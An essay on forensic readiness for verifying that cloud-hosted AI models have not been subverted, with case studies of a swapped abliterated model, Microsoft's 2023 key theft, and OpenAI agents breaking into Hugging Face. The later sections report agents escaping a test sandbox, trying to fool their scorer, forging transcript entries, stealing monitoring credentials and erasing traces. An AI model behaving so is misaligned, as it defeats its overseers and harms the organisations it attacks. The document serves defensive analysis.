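# Digital forensic readiness for verifying that a cloud-hosted AI system has not been subverted

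## Forensic readiness and the parts of a hosted AI system

Digital forensic readiness is the practice of ensuring, before any security incident, that investigators will have the records they need and can trust them. It began with ordinary computer networks and later extended to the cloud, where a company rents computing from a provider instead of running its own machines. Many AI systems now run in the cloud too. The provider keeps a trained model on its servers, and customers send it text over the internet and get text back. After a break-in, the provider has to determine whether the model it serves is still the one that was released, which customers can hardly check for themselves.

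One provider faced that question in November 2026. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an unauthorised party replaced a deployment of a DeepSeek model with an altered copy, which answered customers' requests for about 53 hours. The copy had been "abliterated", meaning that someone had modified its weights (the numbers learned in training that help determine every output) to remove its refusals. When the company tested the altered weights, scores on two capability benchmarks were unchanged, so a customer who used the model for ordinary work had little chance of noticing the replacement. But the copy refused almost no harmful requests. The original model had refused 98 of the 100 prompts in the test set JailbreakBench, 304 of the 313 in StrongREJECT and 198 of the 240 in HarmBench, while the altered copy refused 1, 2 and 0 respectively.

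Prime Intellect does not log requests, so it had no stored traffic to examine. It checked the disks and memory of every machine involved, the recovered copies of the attacker's software, and process-level records of the attacker's sessions. It found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked, and it advised customers who relied on the model's refusals to review their own outputs from those days.

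Statements of this kind vary in strength. After a break-in in July, Hugging Face, which hosts publicly shared models and datasets, told users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and had "verified clean" its published software packages. Verifying a package requires comparing it with something trustworthy. "No evidence" means only that a search found nothing, and its value depends on what the search could have found.

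### Two definitions and a claim about cloud providers

Tan's *Forensic Readiness* (2001) gave the practice two objectives, to collect as much credible evidence as possible and to keep the cost of forensics low when an incident occurs. Rowlingson's *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness* (2004) kept both objectives, defining readiness as an organisation's ability "to maximise its potential to use digital evidence" while minimising the cost of an investigation. *Managing Forensic Recovery in the Cloud* (Weir, Aßmuth and Jäger, 2024) instead defines an organisation as ready if it captures and keeps all the event and user data it would need to determine "the precise nature of any data-loss, system modification or system impairment", whether the cause was intrusion, misuse or failure.

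Their definition suits AI systems well because it names modification alongside theft, but it omits cost. Herman, Iorga and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture*, warn system designers that the more a system helps investigators, the more it may cost to run and the more it may intrude on privacy. A policy of not logging customers' requests is one way to settle this tradeoff. NIST (2024), the US standards agency, accordingly defines readiness as collecting evidence quickly and at minimal cost by dealing with known obstacles in advance. Taken together, these definitions describe forensic readiness as preparation before an incident so that usable, trustworthy evidence of it will exist at acceptable cost.

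Weir and Aßmuth (2024), in *Strategies for Intrusion Monitoring in Cloud Services*, a paper that they first presented in 2017, explain why cloud providers in particular need this. In every standard kind of cloud service, from rented virtual machines to finished applications, the provider controls the underlying infrastructure and the customer has to rely on it. They then make a claim with two parts:

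- **Assurance.** Unless a provider can detect and record illicit operations, nobody has assurance that its services "have not been infiltrated, impaired or subverted".
- **Restoration.** A provider's ability to bring a service back to its earlier condition depends largely on being able to identify "any delta", meaning any difference between the service before the intrusion and the service after it.

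Assurance requires a record of what has happened to a system, while restoration requires a trusted copy to compare it with, and a provider can have one without the other. It might have complete login records but no trusted copy of the model, or have a trusted copy but not know who has accessed its servers. Weir and Aßmuth argue from how intruders behave, not from measurements, and they had conventional cloud services in mind; whether their claim holds up is a separate question. They describe a familiar pattern in which an intruder who has gained control may replace system programs with modified versions and then target the log files. A modified tool for listing running processes can leave out the intruder's own, so inspecting a compromised machine with its own tools proves little.

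### What there is to subvert

A hosted model is always part of a larger system. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the forensic traces that AI systems leave, uses ChatGPT as an example. A web interface, input checks and output processing sit between users and the model, although users think they are talking to the model directly.

A single request passes through most of this machinery. Routing code picks the model and the machine that will answer. Other code assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for that answer: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's text, documents from a retrieval store, notes from the system's memory and results from tools (programs that search, edit files or make payments). A tokenizer cuts the text into numbered pieces called tokens. The serving code runs these through the model's weights,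 sometimes with an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that adjusts the model for a particular use. This produces a probability for each possible next token, and the sampling settings govern which one the system picks. Filters check what comes in or goes out. In an agent, which is a system that acts as well as answers, the output can also call tools. The software and hardware that do all this are called the serving stack.

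An intruder could interfere at any of these points.

| Part | What an unauthorised change could do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Remove refusals, or plant a backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input |
| Adapter | Do the same through a much smaller file, with the base weights untouched |
| Tokenizer | Give the model different tokens from the ones the text should produce |
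| Serving code | Alter inputs or outputs in passing, or load a different model |
| Sampling settings | Make answers erratic, or favour and suppress chosen words |
| System prompt | Change the standing instructions for every conversation at once |
| Routing | Send selected customers or topics to another model |
| Filters | Let blocked material through, or block legitimate material |
| Retrieval store | Put false documents in front of the model |
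| Agent memory | Carry a planted instruction into later sessions |
| Tools | Change what the agent's actions do, or add new powers |
| Logs | Hide a change to any other part |

The intruder at Prime Intellect replaced the weights and left the tokenizer, the serving configuration and the template that formats conversations unchanged. An attacker could also leave the weights alone and change another part of the system. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* (March 2026) reports that the security firm's automated agent gained read and write access to the production database behind the consultancy's internal AI platform. That database held the system prompts. CodeWall did not rewrite them, but an attacker could have, without touching the weights or any code. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412*, McKinsey confirmed the flaw, fixed it within hours and found no evidence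 that anyone had accessed client data.

CodeWall, which sells this kind of testing, added that an altered prompt leaves no log trail. That is true only if the operator keeps no record of writes to the database, and an operator can choose to keep one. The case still shows why checking the weights is not enough, since they could have matched perfectly even if the instructions had been completely rewritten.

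Staeves and colleagues also rated which forensic questions investigators can already answer. They judged that established techniques are enough to find out whether someone replaced a model during deployment. The evidence is in the deployment pipeline and in the packaged copies of the software, which both the sending and receiving companies may have. Investigators do not yet have techniques for working out from a trained model what it is for and what it can do. It is therefore much easier to establish that a model has changed than what the change does. Prime Intellect was fortunate that its intruder had used a publicly available set of altered weights and that the main effect was one that standard tests measure.

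### Who might subvert it and who might check

Outside intruders do get into companies that host models. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many hosts, dropped three of them after planted secrets exposed months of prompt theft. The report gives no evidence that the intruders also altered a model, but someone who can read prompts on a server may need little more access to change what answers them.

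An insider can subvert the system without breaking in, and a supplier can compromise a part before it reaches the provider. A poisoned dataset can corrupt a model during training, and Staeves and colleagues note that backdoors can enter when engineers rewrite components for production.

AI agents are the newest kind of intruder. Hugging Face said an autonomous agent system carried out the July break-in from end to end, and reconstructed the break-in from more than 17,000 recorded events. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the agents were OpenAI models that had escaped their testing environments. An agent that already holds valid credentials inside a provider would have an insider's access and could act as fast as the agents in the July break-in.

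Four parties may want to check whether a system is intact: the developer that trained the model, the cloud provider that runs it, the customer that builds on it and the regulator. What each can conclude depends on what it can get hold of. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish three levels:

- **White-box access** means holding the weights and the training records. The typical holder is the developer.
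- **Grey-box access** means holding the deployment's logs, prompts, retrieval store, tool records and settings, but not the weights or training data. The typical holder is a firm that uses another company's model, and the authors consider this the most common position.
- **Black-box access** means seeing only inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour such as timing. This is where a regulator or an outside response team usually starts.

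The paper illustrates the difference with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and later triggers an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider, with white-box access, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples and can report this with high confidence. The firm can show that a suspicious entry in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a finding of medium confidence. The regulator can show a harmful pattern but cannot tell whether it came from the model or from its inputs, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The case was constructed to fit the scheme, so it does not test the levels.

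Access is patchier in practice, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge. They define the levels by the evidence an investigator has, not by the investigator's job, since cloud providers differ in what they can see. A provider that serves an openly published model has the weights but probably not the training data, while one that rents out machines may see neither. Customers and regulators mostly depend on the provider for evidence. Herman and colleagues build on a list of 62 obstacles to cloud forensics, one group of which concerns whether providers are competent and trustworthy enough to collect evidence when they are the first to respond. The EU's AI Act helps a little. It requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and their providers to report serious incidents, so regulators have some records they can request.

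### Hashes, MACs and signatures

Most integrity checks rely on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whether the input is one log entry or a weights file of several hundred gigabytes. If a single bit of the data changes, the digest almost certainly changes too, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. An investigator who has the digest of the released weights can hash the file on the server and compare the two digests. This detects a swapped weights file without any test prompts.

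But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who can replace both the file and the stored digest can make them match. A message authentication code (MAC) addresses this by adding a secret key. A machine uses the key *k* and a message *m* to compute a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), which it stores beside the message. Anyone with the same key can later check the message by recomputing the tag. An intruder without the key cannot produce a valid tag for altered text. Weir and Aßmuth propose MACs for log entries because machines can compute them quickly.

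The drawback is that anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one. This is tolerable inside one company, but it makes a MAC useless to a regulator who suspects that company. A digital signature separates the two abilities by using a linked pair of keys, a private key that signs and a public key that can only check signatures. A developer can sign the digest of its weights and publish the public key, so that any outsider with a copy of the file can confirm that it is the one the developer signed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing and signing weights and datasets, and Herman and colleagues suggest signed digests for checking log files.

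None of this helps if the intruder has stolen the signing key or controls the machine that computes the digest. A match also shows only that two pieces of data are identical, so if the supplier's original contained a backdoor, a matching copy will contain it too.

### Subversion, authorised change and accident

A mismatch often results from legitimate changes. Developers release new versions, operators edit system prompts, and a retrieval store changes whenever someone adds a document. Subversion is the narrower case of an unauthorised change that makes a system serve someone else's ends while it appears to work normally.

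An employee who is authorised to edit a service can still make a change that nobody approved. Weir and colleagues imagine an authorised employee of a cloud provider who modifies the algorithm behind a service and so alters the results that a customer gets. The customer may eventually notice something odd, but the employee's own activity looks normal because the employee has permission to edit the service. Whether the edit was subversion depends on whether anyone had approved that particular change, which an access log cannot show. The provider needs a separate record of approvals, preferably one that the employee cannot edit.

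Weir and colleagues want records that can reveal accidental damage from "friendly fire" as well as damage from hostile action. Dehghantanha and Homayoun insist that investigators also consider whether a model working exactly as built produced a harmful output without any attack. Staeves and colleagues note that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone introduced a property on purpose or training produced it by chance.

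Records of change are more useful, because a provider that keeps a dated digest of each part and the name of whoever approved it can at least separate approved differences from unapproved ones. The unapproved differences will include accidents as well as attacks, and the investigator has to use the event records to tell them apart. For example, a disk failure that cuts a weights file short leaves different records from a session in which someone stopped a server, replaced the file and restarted the server.

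## Why the records must exist before the intrusion

Weir and Aßmuth make the strong claim that there is no assurance without detection and records. Whether it holds depends on how much reassurance a search should provide when it finds nothing.

### What a clean search is worth

Suppose an investigator searches the records after a suspected break-in and finds no trace of tampering. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the system is clean, and let *m* be the probability that a subversion would leave no trace in the records examined. Assume that a clean system never shows a trace.

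The investigator can then come away with nothing for two reasons. The system may be clean, which has probability *p*, or someone may have subverted it without leaving a trace, which has probability (1 − *p*)*m*. Dividing *p* by the sum of the two gives the probability that the system is clean:

P(clean | no trace found) = p / (p + (1 − p)m)

If *p* is 0.9 and *m* is 1, the answer is 0.90, so the investigator has learned nothing from the search. If *m* is 0.5, the answer rises to about 0.947. If *m* is 0.05, it rises to about 0.994, which cuts the remaining doubt from one chance in ten to about one in 180. After a confirmed break-in, *p* should start lower, and the quality of the records matters even more. If *p* starts at 0.5, the answer is 0.667 when *m* is 0.5 and 0.952 when *m* is 0.05.

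*m* depends on whether anyone recorded the relevant events, whether the records still exist, whether the intruder could edit them, and whether the investigator can understand them. The provider settles most of this before the break-in. Afterwards, an investigator can read the surviving records more carefully but cannot create the missing ones.

The figures above are only illustrations, since *m* is hard to measure. It also varies with the kind of change. A log of every write to the disk that holds the weights might bring *m* close to 0 for a replaced weights file but leave it at 1 for an edited system prompt in a separate database. An intruder who knows which records exist will prefer changes that those records don't capture.

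The assumed rate of false alarms affects the result less. If a clean system showed a suspicious trace one time in five, the figure of 0.994 would fall only to 0.993. False alarms do more harm by leading staff to ignore warnings.

The formula supports a weaker version of Weir and Aßmuth's claim. When *m* is 1, a search adds no assurance, as they say. But assurance comes in degrees, and someone might have other good reasons to think a system is clean. The records also don't have to be the provider's, because an intruder's own machines may hold some. The two cases below can test how far such records help.

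### Microsoft in 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators link to the Chinese state broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a public-private panel that examined major incidents for the US government.

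The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and could use it to forge the tokens that prove to an email server that a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's code made the business email service accept it too. The group stole mail rather than subverting a service, but the investigators faced the same problem of working out what an intruder with valid credentials had done.

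The State Department was the first victim to notice the intrusion. On 15 June its security staff saw unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule analysed MailItemsAccessed, a log that records access to mailboxes. Microsoft offered this log only to customers who paid for a premium service, and few if any of the other victims had it. The alerts could have reflected normal activity, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway and called Microsoft.

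The US cybersecurity agency CISA later imitated the attack as closely as it could without the stolen key, and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. For this attack, then, *m* was close to 0 for customers that had the log and analysed it, and much higher for customers without it. However, the Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail.

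The Commerce Department's premium logging started too late to record the beginning of the intrusion. Microsoft switched it on when it told the department on 23 June that it was a victim, and could not supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. Microsoft did share parts of another audit log, which showed that the group first accessed Commerce's data on 6 June, not on 21 June as Microsoft had first reported. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had similar difficulty verifying what Microsoft said about earlier activity, because the British victims lacked the premium logging.

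Even the start date of the campaign is uncertain, because the standard logs went back only 30 days. Microsoft gave it as 15 May, but the Board heard that the campaign may have begun earlier.

#### The changing account of the stolen key

Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) describes what the company considered the most probable route. A signing system crashed in April 2021, and the automatic snapshot of its memory included the key by mistake. Staff then moved the snapshot to a less protected network for debugging, where the group could have reached it through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft said that "due to log retention policies" it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft.

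Soon after publishing, Microsoft realised that it had not found any snapshot containing the key. It told the Board so in November 2023 but corrected the public version only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, its teams had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and were still working on them. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that the key somehow escaped through operational errors.

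Microsoft's first explanation was plausible, and parts of it may be true. But without logs from 2021, the company had little evidence to test it against the alternatives, and customers believed for six months that Microsoft had found the cause.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It considered the loss of a key far more serious when the company does not know how it happened, because the company then cannot know whether it has fixed the weakness. A developer that signs its model weights also holds a signing key. If an intruder might have copied that key, the developer needs to know when that could have happened, since any signature made after that date could be a forgery.

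Among the Board's recommendations were two about how long to keep records:

- **Access to customers' data.** Providers should log all access to business data, including their own, and give customers those logs without extra charge. They should keep them for at least six months by default.
- **Access to signing keys.** Providers should log all access to the systems that hold such keys. They should keep these logs for as long as the key is in use and at least two years after it expires, and perhaps ten years for the most valuable kinds.

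Six months of records would have easily covered the mail thefts, which were discovered within weeks. They would not have covered the theft of the key if the group took it during its known 2021 intrusion into Microsoft's network, about two years before anyone noticed.

Investigators did get some evidence from the attackers' side. The State Department used a legal order to get a copy of the disk from a rented server the group was using, and its analysts found another compromised account by studying it. After Microsoft withdrew the stolen key, any further attempt to use it had to be hostile, which helped show how far the intrusion had reached. This evidence helped establish whose mail the group had read, but it did not establish how the group had stolen the key.

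### Hugging Face and OpenAI in 2026

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is closer to the problem of a hosted AI system, and both Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose agents broke in, have published accounts. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in an isolated environment and got out through flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. They then combined credentials exposed online with weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing system to run commands on its servers.

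The agents ran code on 41 of the company's production machines, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. They gained full control of at least one production server and administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of servers managed together. They also downloaded four private code repositories and used stolen credentials for the company's private network and messaging system.

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

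| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert reports scanning inside the research network; on-call staff let the test continue | |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have administrator control of the package service; they save its storage and rebuild it | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet through the rebuilt service | |
| 9 July | | First recovered action of the campaign, at 02:28 UTC |
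| 11 July | | Agents run their first commands on production machines |
| 13 July | | Staff cut off the agents; the last recovered action is at 14:14 UTC |
| 16 July | | First public statement |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads staff to stop the tests and contact Hugging Face | Staff confirm that they had already replaced two of the stolen credentials |
| 21 July | Public disclosure | |
| 27 July | | Longer technical report |

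#### Alerts and evidence on each side

OpenAI had two early warnings. Responders to the 27 June alert traced the scanning to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the package service as an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that the agents controlled the service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the agents' messages to each other meant. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

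Hugging Face credited its detection of the intrusion to AI tools that combined signals from several monitors. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of the company's later report, adds that several layers of the company's security software had produced signals, but the company had not ranked them highly enough to connect them during the attack.

Both companies had usable evidence, but Hugging Face got much of its evidence by luck. The agents had used a third party's machine as their base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while fighting off the intrusion. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as saying it rebuilt about 17,600 actions from those logs and then matched them to records from its own platform. If the agents had wiped the third party's machine first, Hugging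 Face would have had only its own records.

Some of those records were hard to read because the agents had encrypted and split up much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered from the same logs after reproducing the agents' encoding. The additional secrets were found through better decoding, not additional records.

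The evidence each company had kept also let them connect their cases. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside account the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account and the address of OpenAI's package service. Until then, Hugging Face had not known whose model was behind the attack.

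#### Who checked from outside

Hugging Face worked with outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. It also invited in researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. These researchers published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

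The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, working from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on their main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the scope and could redact any non-public information. The scope excluded the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The researchers took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. Their data was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

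Wijk and colleagues could, however, read the agents' reasoning, and they concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face could not have worked this out alone. It had inferred from its own records that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test.

The researchers also found that agents had tampered with some of the evidence. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make a transcript display one command when they had run another. About 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained small substitutions of this kind. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different sets of records, but an investigator with only the transcripts would have had to deal with some false entries.

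#### "No evidence of tampering" and "verified clean"

None of this outside work was a published check of Hugging Face's models or software. The public has the company's own statements about them, and those statements are based on different kinds of evidence.

| What Hugging Face looked at | What it reported | Reported basis |
|---|---|---|
| Container images (packaged software ready to run) and published packages | "Verified clean" | Match with expected digests |
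| Source code repositories | Agents had write access, but no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes | Review of the repositories |
| Internal database of the dataset service | Agents read it but did not write to it; no bulk extraction | Network flow logs for the extraction finding |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces (hosted applications) | "No evidence of tampering" | The first statement gives none |

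The digest comparison is the strongest of these checks. It brings *m* close to 0 for an altered package, provided that the agents had not also altered the list of expected digests. But it does not detect an earlier change to the source code, which would have gone into the package before anyone computed its digest. The review of the repositories covers that gap, so both checks are needed.

Hugging Face gave no comparable method for models and datasets, so an outsider cannot estimate *m*. A likely reason is that the company builds its own packages and knows what they should contain, whereas users upload models and change them whenever they like. A changed model file is therefore weak evidence of tampering without a record of who changed it. The agents had used other people's credentials with write permission, so some of their changes could have looked like the work of ordinary users.

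The accounts also disagree on a detail about the source code. OpenAI reports that the agents modified a private Hugging Face repository, proposed a change and triggered the automatic checks that run on proposals. Someone or something then closed the proposal and deleted the branch, and nothing reached a release. This seems to conflict with a review that found no unauthorised commits or branches. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an independent analysis, describes Hugging Face's finding more narrowly, as meaning that no unauthorised change shipped. On that reading, both companies could be right. But a reviewer who looked only at the repository as it stood afterwards could easily have missed the deleted branch.

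On its own side, OpenAI similarly confirmed that the agents had stored a container image of their own under the name of a trusted one, but found no evidence that any other system had downloaded or run it. Investigators can confirm the substitution by examining the stored file, but any conclusion about whether the file was used in the past is only as reliable as the download records. OpenAI also reported no effect on its products, though its report doesn't describe any comparison of model weights with a reference copy.

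#### What the longer report left open

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) came out on 27 July, eleven days after the first statement, with a far more detailed timeline and firmer conclusions. The first statement had reported only "no evidence" of tampering with models. The new report's summary says that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages "were affected". The new reconstruction justifies some of that extra confidence, but not certainty, because the 17,600 actions are the ones that the company was "able to recover", and it deciphered most but not all of the agents' encrypted material.

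Several other points stayed open:

- Hugging Face could not confirm that the five datasets held test answers. It judged from their names and files that they were connected with the test.
- Its findings about the internal database cover the servers that it examined and the logs that it reviewed. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that these limits do not rule out data leaving by some other way.
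- It could only infer what the agents were trying to do, and outside researchers with better records later read their motives differently.
- Nobody had independently confirmed the reconstruction, which noze listed as an open question at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to it, so it was not wholly separate from OpenAI's own account either.

Hugging Face later corrected the report, which had described the campaign as lasting about four and a half days, to clarify that the agents spent only about two and a half of those days inside its own systems. Investigators need this distinction because the length of an intrusion determines which logs to search. Hugging Face also toned down its description of the datasets and corrected its account of who had set up the outside machine.

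In September, outside researchers reported many previously unknown behaviours in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, including attempts by the agents to remove traces of their work. The researchers used only public information, including material that the agents had left on public websites. The two companies had full access to their own logs but had not already published all of this, which is a reason to treat any list of an intruder's actions as a minimum.

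### Can a provider just rebuild?

A provider with a trusted copy of its model and software might hope to avoid this work by wiping its machines, reloading everything from the copy and issuing new credentials, without finding out what the intruder did. This is appealing for a hosted model because a released model's weights do not change from day to day. The provider loses nothing by reloading them, and customers get a working service back sooner. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised servers before it finished assessing whether the agents had touched customers' data.

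OpenAI's experience shows the danger. Its rebuilt package service went live early on 6 July, with the known flaw blocked and a shared credential removed. Less than 47 hours later, agents were using it to reach the public internet again, this time through a different flaw. OpenAI had investigated before rebuilding, so its case doesn't show what happens when a team rebuilds without investigating. A longer investigation might not have found the second flaw, which nobody knew about at the time. But if staff had understood how persistently the agents had been looking for a way out, they might not have resumed the hacking tests on 7 July.

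An intruder can also leave the means to regain access in stored data. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service's storage, and used them to get administrator access again. A provider that reinstalls its software but keeps its data may therefore let the intruder back in.

The provider also needs to reload a copy from before the intrusion, and it cannot choose one safely without knowing roughly when the intrusion began. Microsoft's 30-day logs left that date in doubt. The weights may have a signed original from the developer, but a retrieval store or an agent's memory changes constantly, so restoring an old version deletes legitimate entries along with any planted ones.

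Rebuilding also doesn't help people who have already used the service. Prime Intellect could tell its customers which 53 hours of answers to review because it could determine when the model had been replaced. A provider that had only reloaded the weights would have had a clean model but couldn't have identified which answers came from the altered one. So a provider should usually rebuild quickly, but copy the disks and memory first.

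### Does attestation make forensics unnecessary?

Another possible shortcut is attestation, a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of which software and data a machine has loaded. If a provider had such statements for every server at every moment, an investigator could check whether the approved model was running at a given time and would have little need to reconstruct an intruder's movements.

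A stored attestation that covers the weights would be better evidence that nobody had swapped them than any search of login records, so the argument is largely right on that one question. But the attestation helps a later investigator only if someone requested it at the time, stored it where the intruder could not alter it, and kept a list of approved values to compare it with. Attestation is itself a record that the provider has to arrange in advance, so it does not remove the need for such preparation.

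Attestation would also have missed the start of both attacks, because the intruders got in through genuine software. Storm-0558's forged passes worked because of a mistake in Microsoft's code, and the Board reported that Microsoft found no sign of an intrusion into its identity system. The servers could have attested correctly that they were running the software Microsoft had approved while the group read the mail. At Hugging Face, the agents first gave the company's data-processing program a malicious dataset, and the program returned secrets from the machine it was running on. The code the agents later ran on the servers might have shown up, depending on what the attestation covered. But to lock the agents out, Hugging Face had to know which credentials they had taken, and a list of loaded software does not show that.

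## What to record at each layer of the service

A provider needs records from every layer of its service, because no single kind of record is enough to rule out subversion later. Weir and colleagues divide a computing system into hardware, operating system, middleware (the software between the operating system and the applications) and application. The security of each layer depends on the ones below it, so an intruder who controls the operating system can feed false information to an application's log. In the cloud, the intruder may also be another customer on the same physical machine, or a customer who has broken out of a virtual machine into the software that runs it.

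### Events from hardware to user

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the evidence that someone investigating an AI system might collect, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) lists the events that an agent's software should log. Neither list includes reads and writes of the stored weights, which matter most for detecting a swapped model. A provider that added those and some other administrative events would record roughly the following.

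| Layer | Events to record | What they help to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Start-ups, firmware updates, repairs, attestation results | Tampering beneath the operating system |
| Machines, physical or virtual | Creation, reset and deletion; software image; programs started | Servers or programs that the provider did not deploy |
| Weight storage | Every read, write, copy and deletion of weights and adapters, with the account and machine responsible | Replaced or stolen weights |
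| Builds and deployments | Source version, digest of the finished package, approver, servers that received it | Altered serving code or tokenizer |
| Configuration | Old and new versions of system prompts, sampling settings, routing rules, filters and tool lists | Changed instructions, or customers sent to another model |
| Administrator access | Logins, new permissions, use of keys and other secrets, changes to logging | Misuse of valid credentials |
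| Model loading | Digests of the weights, adapter and configuration that each server loads | Approved files in storage but different ones in use |
| Requests | Time, account, server, model version and settings; the context and output, or digests of them | Altered answers to particular customers |
| Agent actions | Tool calls and results, permission checks, retrieved documents, changes to memory, new add-ons | Actions that no user or operator asked for |

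Model loading needs its own log entry because a new weights file has no effect until a server loads it. A file replaced on Monday might not affect customers until the servers restart on Friday. An intruder could also start a server with weights downloaded from elsewhere, and the log of the provider's own store would look normal. A digest of the weights recorded at loading would expose either substitution, unless the intruder also controlled the program that computed it.

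Logs of reads from the weight store help check where each server got its weights. If a server is running a model but never read the approved file, it must have got the weights from somewhere else, possibly a legitimate local copy. An unexplained read may mean that someone has stolen the weights and can now prepare an altered version.

Configuration records should include the old and new text. If an entry shows only that someone updated a system prompt at 14:02, an investigator cannot tell from it whether the change fixed a typo or planted an instruction.

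An empty log supports a conclusion only if logging was working. Each machine should send a short entry at fixed intervals so that investigators can tell an hour with nothing to record from an hour when logging was off. Without these entries, investigators might not notice that an hour of logs is missing, even though the chance *m* that a subversion left no trace could be 1 for that hour.

Pirch and colleagues found that most agents write to a simple log file that malicious add-ons can overwrite, and their tampering succeeded against three of the four agents they tested. Those agents run on users' machines, so hosted agents may keep better records.

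### Connecting records from different layers

According to Weir and colleagues, even complete logs at every layer would not be enough, because somebody has to work out how the logged events are related. They describe a "multi-level interpretation problem", in which events that look anomalous at one level may result from legitimate actions at a lower level. In their example, an authorised employee alters a service's algorithm. Investigators may start with the customer's activity, because the trouble appeared there, and find nothing wrong with it.

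Their solution is to correlate timestamps from all the layers to build a single chronology. They did not test this, but an invented case can show how it would work. Suppose a customer complains that its shopping assistant has started to favour one supplier, and the provider finds these records:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Configuration store | An authorised employee saves a new system prompt |
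| 14:03:05 | Deployment system | Rollout of the new prompt begins |
| 14:03:20 | Server 1 | New prompt loaded |
| 14:03:31 | Request log | Server 1 gives the first answer that favours the supplier |
| 14:09:50 | Server 40 | New prompt loaded; rollout complete |

Each entry looks normal by itself, but together they link the odd answers to a particular edit. The investigator can then check whether anyone approved it. The gradual rollout also allows a comparison, because for about six minutes some servers had the new prompt while others had the old one. If only the servers with the new prompt favoured the supplier, a change in customers' questions is unlikely to be the explanation.

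This method depends on accurate clocks. If one clock may be wrong by up to *a* seconds and another by up to *b*, an investigator can be sure which of two events came first only if their timestamps differ by more than *a* + *b*. If the request log and server 1 use separate clocks, each accurate to within a second, the 11-second gap between loading the prompt and giving the first odd answer is enough to show that the prompt was loaded first. If each clock could be ten seconds out, the odd answer might have come first, in which case the new prompt could not have caused it. Herman and colleagues list timestamp synchronisation among the obstacles to cloud forensics.

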